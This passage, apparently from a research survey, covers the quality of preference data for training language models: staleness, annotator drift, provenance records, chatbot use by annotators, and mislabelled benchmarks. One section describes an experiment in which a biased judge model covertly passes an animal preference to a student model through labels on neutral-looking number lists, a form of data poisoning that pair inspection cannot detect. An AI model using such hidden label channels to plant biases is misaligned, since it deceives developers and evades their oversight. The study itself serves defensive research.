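$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta;d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}};d),$$

where $\theta_{\text{val}}$ is a copy of the model trained on the validation pairs. They keep pairs in the middle range of both. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the selected 64% of pairs raised the win rate over the starting model on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 87.1%, compared with 80.9% for Huang, Wu and colleagues' combined gap. With Qwen3-8B the two methods were nearly level, at 71.5% and 71.1%. The discarded pairs weren't useless, since models trained only on them still beat their starting models on AlpacaEval.

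### Evidence on honesty and safety

Most of these experiments measured chat quality or skills. TruthfulQA was Pan and colleagues' only test related to honesty, and they did not report its results for the experiment that separates the gap from the quality of the chosen response.

There is more evidence on safety, but it doesn't settle which gaps to select. Lin and colleagues' clear pairs raised the win rate on harmlessness by 3.5 to 16.4 points. The largest gain was with Mistral-7B, where a random 60% of the data also raised it, by 8.6 points. Lin and colleagues also tested their reward models for sycophancy and other risky tendencies, which fluctuated widely but were somewhat lower overall. But reward models trained on Qi and colleagues' hard pairs scored 1.4 to 4.3 points higher on RewardBench's safety questions than models trained on all the data.

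Developers can use influence to select training pairs for a particular behaviour, because they choose the validation pairs. If the validation pairs were about admitting ignorance or refusing dangerous requests, a high score would mean that a training pair moves the model towards that behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took their validation pairs from UltraFeedback, so their scores measure how much a training pair moves the model towards the preferences in UltraFeedback, including any preference for style over substance.

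## Timeliness

A preference pair can go out of date when the model in training changes and no longer writes responses like those in the pair. It can also go out of date when people raise their standards, facts change, or the developer rewrites the guidelines for annotators. The classical formula compares a record's age with its shelf life, which suits these changes in the world much better than changes in the model.

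A pair that is three months old and has a useful life of six months has a timeliness of (1 − 3/6)^s, which is 0.5 if s is 1 and 0.25 if s is 2. If the developer trains the policy overnight, the score barely changes because the pair is only a day older, but the policy may now write very different answers. If the developer instead leaves the policy unchanged for three months, the score falls to zero even though the responses are as typical of the model as before. Ending the useful life at the next training run would not solve this problem for a public dataset, because developers use it for many models, each with its own training schedule.

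A dataset can also lose value through use. Shen and colleagues suggest that a dataset should be less useful for training a reward model if the underlying language model has already been trained on it with RLHF.

### Distance from the current policy

Pairs are on-policy if the model now in training wrote the responses, and off-policy if another model did. In ordinary RLHF, the pairs start out on-policy and become less so with every training step. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the reward model learns from the starting model's responses but then has to score a policy that writes differently, so its scores keep rising while the quality that people see levels off or falls. More pairs from the starting model would not fix this, because a reward model only approximates human preferences,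 and the best approximation for the old responses is generally not the best one for the new.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals on the same pairs, with more weight on the pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

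where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current policy. On summaries and chatbot answers, this produced better policies than ordinary RLHF or DPO, without any new labels.

The same weights can measure how stale a dataset is. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. When it generated the pairs, it gave answer A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. After training, it gives A 10%, B 40% and C 50%. The table shows what to expect from 100 random pairs, excluding those with two answers of the same kind.

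| Pair | Number in the old data | Weight | Number the current policy would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| A and C | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B and C | 8 | 5 | 40 |

The comparison that now matters most, B against C, is the rarest in the data. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information survives such reweighting, and dividing it by the number of pairs $N$ gives a score with a maximum of 1:

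$$\text{Freshness} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The 58 pairs in the table have a freshness of 58²/(58 × 211.6), or 0.27, so they are worth about 16 pairs from the current policy. If the policy had not changed, every weight would be 1 and the freshness would also be 1, however old the pairs were.

This score can be high even when the old data lacks answers the policy now gives. If the old data contained only A–B pairs, all the weights would be 0.2 and the freshness would be a perfect 1, although the policy now gives answer C half the time. Developers should report the average weight as well as the freshness, because the average should be close to 1 and would be only 0.2 in this case.

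Ackermann and colleagues point out that an earlier method did not divide by the old model's probabilities and used only the likelihood under the current policy, which is correct only if the old model wrote every possible response equally often. In the example, that method would give the 40 A–B pairs the same total weight as the 8 B–C pairs, even though the current policy would write B–C pairs five times as often.

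Real responses are hundreds of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the ratios multiply. If the current policy makes each token just 1% more likely than the old model did, a 300-token response becomes about 20 times as likely. A few pairs can then dominate the total, so Ackermann and colleagues mention raising the weights to a power below 1 to flatten them. For comparing datasets, it is simpler to average the logarithm of the ratio over all $T$ tokens in the responses:

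$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token } t)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{token } t)}.$$

If the old model typically gave each token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.4, the distance is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. If the policy gives it 0.1, the distance is 1.61.

To compute either measure, a developer must know which model wrote each response and be able to run it, or have its stored probabilities. If a dataset doesn't name the models, as with HelpSteer3, the developer can only compare how likely the policy finds the dataset's responses with how likely it finds its own. This comparison is less precise because plain, predictable text gets a high likelihood regardless of who wrote it.

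### When a model's own responses help

Distance measures how stale a pair is, but a stale pair can still be better to train on than a fresh one. Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing part of an off-policy dataset. For 10% or 20% of UltraFeedback's prompts, the Tülu model they were about to train with DPO wrote eight responses, and a reward model picked the best one for the pair.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
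|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

A 10% share of on-policy data raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good, but by only 1.9 points when they were poor. Doubling the share brought no further gain. Truthfulness fell by about two points in the dataset with good chosen responses, even though chat quality improved.

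The gain with poor responses may be even smaller. The scores in the 0% row match a run whose chosen responses came from the low tier, but the average quality reported for the mixed data matches the medium tier. An unmixed run with medium-tier responses scored 26.7, and compared with that run the gain would be only 1.0. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the responses being on-policy. Pan and colleagues describe the new responses as rejected, but in their published procedure a new response becomes the chosen one if it scores higher than the old one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better chosen responses.

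Other experiments compare the two kinds of data directly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either the dataset's responses, which other models wrote, or responses from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 score. Before the second round, each model was trained once on the dataset's responses.

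| Model | Round | Dataset's responses | Own responses | Own responses judged better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First | +3.14 | +9.45 | 62% |
| | Second | +0.10 | +12.84 | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B | First | +12.65 | +5.58 | 40% |
| | Second | +3.00 | +12.51 | 66% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | First | +0.16 | −1.60 | 23% |
| | Second | +0.47 | −1.05 | 25% |

Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, and more from its own after one round of training. Sun and colleagues attribute this change to how well the model can already write. A weak model seldom produces a good response, so it learns less from comparing its own attempts than from a varied set of responses by others. Once it writes well, it needs to learn which of its own good responses is best. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly reports that a basic Mistral model improved more with pairs from a much stronger model than with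 on-policy pairs, which come from the model being trained, but that on-policy pairs worked better for two models that had already been through more post-training.

The last column of the table shows the results of a quick test that Sun and colleagues propose for choosing between on-policy data and the dataset. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the policy's responses with two from the dataset. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should use on-policy data. The test was right in all six rows, but it has failed elsewhere. After Zephyr had first trained on its own responses, its responses won 58% of the comparisons, yet it gained more from training on the dataset (8.52 points) than on its own responses (5.46). With a different training method, Llama-3's responses won 66%, but training on its own responses cut its score from 28.9 to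 12.7.

The value of on-policy data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the method and the number of pairs fixed and changed only the source of the responses. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy data gave a higher win rate than off-policy data in mathematics (by 5.72 points) and coding (by 7.02), but a lower one in creative writing (by 2.85) and personal recommendations (by 3.29). The overall averages were nearly equal, at 27.3 and 27.9, so a single score would have hidden these differences. An equal mix of the two reached 29.4. With a Tülu model, the mix scored 20.6, compared with 15.2 for on-policy data and 14.2 for off-policy data.

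A model's own answers to an open-ended question tend to be similar, whereas the answers in UltraFeedback come from many models. Old pairs may therefore be worth keeping for open-ended questions, because they contain answers that the policy would not generate. All three comparisons used models as judges and mainly measured chat quality, not honesty or safety.

### Collecting labels in repeated rounds

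Developers can keep pairs fresh by collecting them in rounds. The current policy writes a batch of responses, annotators compare them, the developer trains the policy on the results, and the new policy writes the next batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic from 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 as early examples of this procedure, which is still in use.

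Kim and colleagues also prove why collecting pairs in rounds can help. If the starting model rarely writes the best responses, few of its pairs contain them. A round of training makes them more common, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons. For a simplified class of policies, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many pairs if they all come from the starting model, but only a fixed number of additional pairs if each batch comes from the current policy. The proof requires batches above a minimum size and labels that always follow the same underlying rewards.

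That last condition is hard to meet because human labels are slow and expensive. Developers often have a model label the later rounds, and Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting. If that annotator is a reward model trained on the first round's pairs, it is out of date even though the responses it labels are new, which is the problem Ackermann and colleagues describe. A developer can check for this by having people label a small sample in every round. If the reward model matched their labels on 75% of pairs in the first round and 62% in the fourth, the reward model needs new human data.

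Errors can also build up from one round to the next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models the process as a loop in which the trained policy generates future preference data or becomes the next reference model. If annotators slightly favour long answers, the next batch will contain longer answers, and the short ones that could have corrected the bias will become rare.

### Changes in people's standards

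The best measurement of drift over months comes from Arena. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change in that period. Voters did not know which models they were judging and could reject both answers as bad.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts do not seem to be the reason, since the rise was still 1.57 points a month after controlling for prompt type and difficulty, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. The same voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who voted does not fully explain the rise. People who arrived later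 were harsher from their first recorded vote.

Relative judgements were much steadier. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model did not change (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The share fell during 2023, but that year's data had few votes and covered a small set of early models.

The classical formula is useful here because the drift can be used to calculate a shelf life. The rate at which people reject both answers shifts by 1.71 points a month, so a developer who can tolerate a shift of five points should treat these labels as out of date after 5/1.71, or about three months. Labels that only record which response is better have no measurable expiry date in the 2024 data. Pooling old and new pairs is therefore much safer than pooling old and new ratings, or keeping every response that people called acceptable at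 the time.

Chen and colleagues also corrected for the drift by estimating each month's shift from pairs that did not involve a given model, then subtracting it from that model's results. This cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Someone collecting preference data could do the same by including a fixed set of old pairs in every round. If annotators reject both responses in 15% of the fixed pairs in January and 25% in June, while the rate for new pairs rises from 18% to 30%, then ten points of the twelve-point rise for new pairs come from the annotators and two from the responses.

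Model rankings can stay stable even when people's tastes change. If two models write answers of similar length, voters could come to dislike long answers without changing how often the stronger model wins. The Arena log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether people would judge the same answers differently over time.

Asking the same people again is a more direct test, but the existing evidence covers days rather than months. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. People changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. For models trained on one person's choices, error rates were 16 percentage points higher for the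 least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A model should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues argue that the two cases cannot be told apart from choices alone. They recommend asking people for their reasons.

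Repeating comparisons within a session at least separates drift from momentary noise. The earlier formula for whether two annotators really share a preference also works for one person at two times. Suppose people repeat their choice 90% of the time within a session and 82% of the time after six months. If they are equally consistent on both occasions, their preference is unchanged on (0.82 + 0.90 − 1)/(2 × 0.90 − 1), or 90%, of pairs and has changed on the other 10%.

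### Changes in facts and guidelines

The classical formula works best for facts. An answer that names the current holder of an office expires when someone new takes over, and an answer about a software library may last until the next major version. Developers can set a shelf life for each topic and recheck only the pairs that have passed it.

Guidelines don't change on a schedule like that. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), people who work on data for self-driving cars describe having to adapt to new annotation rules, often without updated documents or proper training, which leads to rework and inconsistent labels. Careful planning doesn't necessarily prevent such changes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes relabelling the ImageNet image dataset with trained annotators and guidelines based on earlier studies of its problems. The team still had to revise the class definitions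 partway through, then have annotators go back over finished images using the final rules.

Preference labels probably go out of date more easily than image labels, because the guidelines define what "better" means. If a developer first tells annotators to reward thorough answers and later tells them to penalise padding, two identical pairs can have opposite labels, each correct under the guidelines in force at the time. A reward model trained on the mixture learns that length hardly matters.

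The guideline version is more reliable than a date for showing which rules an annotator followed, since some annotators will keep working from the old document for a while after a change. If each record includes the version, the developer can have people relabel a random 200 of the old pairs under the new rules and another 200 under the old ones. If 30% of labels change under the new rules and 12% under the old, the new rules account for many of the changes and the old pairs need relabelling. If the two rates are about the same, the new rules have not made the old labels less reliable.

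## Believability and the record of where labels came from

Someone who downloads a set of preference pairs cannot tell from the labels whether they came from a programmer who ran both programs or from a non-expert in a hurry who asked a chatbot. The data users in Wang and Strong's survey counted believability and reputation as part of quality, but both describe users' opinions of the data, which can be wrong. The HH-RLHF dataset comes from a leading AI company and researchers have used it for years, yet reward models trained on it contradict about a quarter of its labels.

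A record of how people produced each label is a better reason to trust the label, because others can check the record. Such a record provides traceability, which Wang and Strong dropped from their list of data quality dimensions.

### What to record

| Field | What to store | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | A pseudonymous identifier and relevant expertise, or the name and version of a model | Finding severe, careless or unusually influential annotators |
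| Instructions | The version of the guidelines, or the full prompt given to a model | Separating mistakes from changes in the rules |
| Pay and time | Pay including unpaid waiting, the time allowed and the time taken | Finding rushed work |
| Assistance | Whether the annotator saw a model's suggestion or consulted a model | Separating human judgements from borrowed ones |
| Source of the responses | The model, its version and its sampling settings | Measuring how far the responses are from the current policy |
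| Processing | Every individual vote, the merging rule and the filters | Recovering disagreement that merging hides |

An identifier shows which account judged a pair, but not which person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for annotation companies such as Outlier and CrowdGen, and for Prolific. A buyer may lack the expertise listed in the account's profile and live in a different country. Showing an account old pairs again can help, since a sudden change in its answers may mean that someone else has taken it over.

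Pay and time limits affect how much care annotators can take. In a survey by the American trade union CWA, data workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who received an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The hourly rate can overstate what people earn, because most are not paid while they wait for tasks. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and spends eight unpaid hours waiting earns an average of $11.76 an hour. These figures don't show that low pay leads to worse labels, but a developer who stores the time allowed for each task can check whether tight limits do.

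Assistance needs its own field because using assisted labels as gold labels can make a model look much more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared GPT-4's labels for short quotations with the majority vote of five people. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose to 0.79 when the annotators had first seen GPT-4's suggestions, because their answers had moved towards the model's.

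If a model judged the pairs, the record should identify the model and the tools, instructions and labelled examples it was given, because a change to any of these could change the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, lists its labelling models, some of which could search the web. These models received the human annotators' guidelines, without the passages on using language models, and up to eight labelled examples with each pair.

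Filtering rules matter because removing pairs on which annotators' scores differed widely, as may have happened with HelpSteer3, makes annotators look more consistent than they were.

A simple measure of traceability multiplies the share of pairs with a complete record by the share of those records that prove correct:

$$\text{Traceability} = \frac{\text{pairs with a complete record}}{\text{all pairs}} \times \frac{\text{records confirmed}}{\text{records checked}}.$$

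If 900 of 1,000 pairs have complete records, and 90 of a random 100 match the payment and software logs, traceability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. HelpSteer3's public release would score zero if the annotator and the source of each response were required fields. Its labels could still be correct, but outsiders could not check where they came from.

### How often annotators use language models

The most direct evidence comes from people's chat histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the studies they had completed. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. In a separate survey, they asked other Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI on a study.

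For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform for paid online tasks. They flagged people who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested they had. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked researchers whether they had noticed model-written answers in their own data.

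| Study | Who | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 Prolific workers, 712,930 submissions, 2022–2026 | Chat histories | AI help in 1.0% of submissions; 68% of workers had used it at least once |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 504 Prolific workers, 2026 | Direct question | 11% said they had ever used it |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 Prolific workers, 2025 | Copying, pasting and admissions | 8% of workers flagged |
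| Xu and Malkin | 49 Mechanical Turk workers, 2025 | Copying, pasting and admissions | 84% of workers flagged |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | 100 researchers, 2025–2026 | What they noticed in free-text answers | 44% had seen it |

These results conflict less than they seem because they measure different things. The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed at least one case, so it is weak evidence of the share of answers affected. The difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is real and very large, although about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

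Workers seem to underreport using ChatGPT on studies. About 63% of the workers in Sehgal and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as the chat histories suggest, at least 43% of all workers should have reported doing so, but only 11% did. An indirect question that hid individual answers gave a similar figure, 14%. Some workers may have forgotten a single use among many studies. The 68% may also be too high, because each person had about 1,750 submissions on average, and one misclassified chat was enough to count someone as a user.

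For preference data, the 1% figure is encouraging but may be too low. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. People who annotate full-time for AI companies may also behave differently from people who take part in academic studies. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors who train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Only people who were caught lost their jobs, so we can't tell from these cases how common this is.

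An average also doesn't show how unevenly the use is spread. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. HH-RLHF has 115 annotators, so one person with an average workload who passed every comparison to a chatbot would affect nearly 1% of the dataset. Developers should therefore estimate assistance for each annotator as well as for the whole dataset.

A model's label may be as good as a person's, or better for a factual question. But if several annotators consult the same model, their labels share its errors, which raises agreement between them and leaves the dataset with fewer independent opinions. The labels may also pick up the model's biases, such as favoring flattery.

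### How far to trust detection

Most detection methods look for model-written text, but a preference label is a click. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers does not screen. The risk of losing payment hardly discourages AI use either, since researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI.

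Even for text, the signs of chatbot use are weak. Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers most often relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. The people Xu and Malkin flagged, however, took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Fast completion may be a sign of carelessness, but a developer who uses it to find chatbot users could miss most of them.

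Leaving the page is one of the few signals of model use that would also work for labels given by clicking. In Xu and Malkin's data, frequent switching between browser tabs matched their other evidence for 79.9% of participants. A rule that called everyone honest would have matched for 77%, because they had flagged only 46 of the 199 participants. They also had no proof of who had used a model. They rely partly on self-reports, and nobody on Prolific admitted to using one.

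False accusations become a serious problem when few labels come from chatbots. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest labels. It flags 90 chatbot labels and 495 honest ones, so about five in six flagged labels are honest. Annotators can lose pay or work because of such flags. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of the researchers who had noticed model-written answers rejected submissions, and the same share blocked workers.

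Agreement between annotators can help show whether labels were copied from a model, even when there is no text to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly workers' answers are related once a model's own labels are taken into account. For example, if a model is right on 70% of the pairs where it prefers Response 1, two honest annotators who are each right 84% of the time will each choose Response 1 on 64% of those pairs. They would agree 54% of the time if their answers were otherwise unrelated, but they actually agree 73% of the time because both respond to the quality of the responses. Someone who copies the model always chooses Response 1 on these pairs, and so agrees with an honest annotator 64% of the time. That is exactly the rate expected by chance, so the copier can be detected by the lack of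 extra agreement.

This simple version fails if the developer checks against the wrong model, because two people who copy some other model would agree with each other more than expected and look honest. It could also penalise an honest person with unusual tastes, so a low score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

Efforts to prevent AI use have limits too. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of 50, compared with four of 50 without the request, but that difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Nearly 14% of participants then sent no keystroke data, which suggests that some had tampered with the page, and 29% gave useless or unrelated answers. Prohibition can also reduce quality. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that workers asked not to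 use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. Developers should let annotators declare assistance without losing pay, and use repeated or supervised judgements to check the few who supply the most labels.

### A biased judge and neutral-looking data

A developer may know that a model judged the pairs and still miss a bias in the model's labels. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge model could pass on a bias toward an animal through its labels on lists of numbers.

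They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. One copy, the student, had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The other copy was the judge, which they instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. They calculated how much this instruction changed the probability that the judge gave to each continuation $c$:

$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{animal-loving prompt}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

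If the instruction makes a list of numbers twice as likely, the list's score is ln 2, or 0.69. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response. The researchers trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs. They also trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control student on pairs selected without the animal prompt.

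They then asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often one student gave the target animal a higher probability than another did. The last row comes from a different experiment, in which the judge chose which of two continuations it preferred.

| Comparison | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels beat reversed labels | 82% | 96% | 52% |
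| Original labels beat control | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| Reversed labels beat control | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| Original labels beat reversed labels, judge names its choice | 0% | 12% | 34% |

For cats and lions, the original labels moved the student towards the judge's animal and the reversed labels moved it away. The average difference between the two students was about ten times as large for these animals as for pandas (13.3 and 13.2, against 1.4). Someone reading the pairs could not have found the cause, because both students trained on the same lists of numbers and only the labels differed.

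The result is weaker for ordinary labelling, where developers usually ask a judge for a verdict, as in the last row, instead of comparing its probabilities under two prompts. In that row, students trained on the original labels showed less preference for the target animal than those trained on reversed labels. For cats, the difference was opposite to the judge's preference on all 50 questions. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness to hidden bias, but it also shows that two students can differ consistently without adopting the judge's preference. The 96% figure does not mean that 96% of training runs would show the effect, because the questions are variations on one question put to the same trained models.

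A second round of training strengthened the bias when the students only imitated the chosen responses, but weakened it with DPO, where the difference for cats fell from 13.3 to 8.2. The judge and the student were copies of the same model, which earlier research suggests makes it easier for a bias to pass between them. In real preference data, differences in quality between the responses might drown out such a faint signal. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden bias under favourable conditions, but not that this is common.

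Inspecting training data can fail to reveal deliberate tampering. In this experiment, a record of the judge's prompt would have revealed the bias immediately, but someone with only the pairs would have needed a way to predict the hidden effects of training on them. The labelling software should save the prompt automatically, because a person who wants to hide a bias will not record it.

### Whether documentation improves data

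In a datasheet, a dataset's makers explain why they created the dataset, what it contains, and how they collected and processed it. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that dataset users seldom use datasheets, partly because the answers are open-ended and don't measure quality. They also found that recent papers from major conferences reported little about annotators. Conference checklists often allow only "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which makes it hard to record that people labelled the data with a model's help.

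Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics, which has scoring criteria for ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotators and quality assurance. They scored 100 dataset papers by hand and used language models to score papers from other conferences. The scores make documentation easier to compare, but they depend on what the papers report, so a dataset with bad labels could score higher than one with good labels if its paper describes them more clearly.

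There is little evidence that either scheme leads to better data or models. Winata and colleagues studied papers, not models trained on the datasets. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* credits dataset cards, a similar document, with improving collaboration and decisions, but does not measure these benefits. A proper test would randomly assign some annotation teams to complete a datasheet before collecting data, then check every team's labels against gold labels and train models on each team's data.

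The case for specific fields is stronger. Huang and colleagues' reliability estimates depend on annotator identifiers, and Ackermann and colleagues' correction for stale responses depends on the old model's probabilities. Both methods generally produced better policies. The information they use is attached to individual pairs, and a general description of the dataset cannot replace it.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

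European law will soon require some developers to keep part of this record. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. A company that uses preference pairs to train a system for ranking job applicants would have to comply. Training a general-purpose model on human feedback does not by itself bring the model under Article 10. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

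The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* uses several of the classical dimensions. It makes fitness for use a legal requirement by requiring data to suit the system's intended purpose, represent the people and settings involved well enough, and have as few errors and gaps as the developer can manage. Developers must also have suitable practices covering the data's origin, annotation, labelling and cleaning. They must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which concerns validity.

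Article 10 sets no minimum for accuracy or agreement, and it doesn't define what counts as an error when people can legitimately disagree. A developer could reasonably treat a misclick as an error and a minority opinion as correct data, but would need individual votes and repeated judgements to tell them apart.

These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. This was partly because technical standards were delayed. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers collecting preference data now for a system they plan to launch in 2028 should keep the records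 from the start, because two years later they may not be able to reconstruct who judged a pair or under which instructions.

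## Datasets used to evaluate models

Wrong labels do more damage in a test than in training. Random errors partly cancel out when a model learns from many labels, but each test label directly determines whether a model gains a point.

Suppose every question offers two answers, a share $e$ of the labels in the answer key is wrong, and a model truly picks the right answer with probability $a$. It gains a point if it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its expected score follows the formula for random label flips:

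$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With 5% wrong labels, even a perfect model scores only 95%:

| True accuracy | Score | Points lost to wrong labels | Points lost to the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| 96% | 91.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The three-point gap between the last two models is measured as 2.7 points. The weaker model makes four times as many mistakes as the stronger one but appears to make only one and a half times as many. Five in six of the stronger model's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key.

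Random label errors leave models in the right order on average, but errors that a model shares with the answer key can rank it above a more accurate model. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong labels, and a third model was trained on data containing the same mistakes. It correctly answers 912 of the 950 sound questions and repeats the key's mistake on 39 of the 50 mislabeled ones. It scores 95.1%, higher than the model that answers 99% of the questions correctly, although only 92.3% of its own answers are correct.

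### Audits of answer keys and test cases

Some widely used tests have far more than 5% faulty items. Land and Bikel checked seven benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), four of which test how well reward models and judges pick the better response. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) covers the test pairs of HH-RLHF. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) cover two tests in which models change real software and hidden test cases check the result.

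| Benchmark | Items examined | Found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat pairs | 349 | 32% flagged as likely mislabelled |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 112 | 21% flagged |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 165 | 4% flagged |
| HH-RLHF test pairs | 450 suspects out of 8,552 | 191, or 2.2% of all pairs |
| SWE-bench Verified | The 138 hardest of 500 | 59% of those, or at least 16% of all tasks |
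| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 suspects out of 731 | 27% of all tasks by one review, 34% by another |

Land and Bikel borrowed their method from the design of school exams. They gave 20,986 questions to 114 models and described the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key as

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, $c$ is the success rate of very weak models and $d$ is the success rate of very strong ones. If the answer key is right, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged it if $d=0$ fitted better, meaning that stronger models were less likely to give the key's answer.

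This flagged 874 questions, about 5%. When GPT-5.4 weighed several strong models' judgements of each question, it classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. At those rates, between 6 and 7% of all the questions are mislabelled or subjective, because there are so many unflagged questions that even 3% of them adds substantially to the total. But the evidence is partly circular, since strong models were used both to flag questions and to check them.

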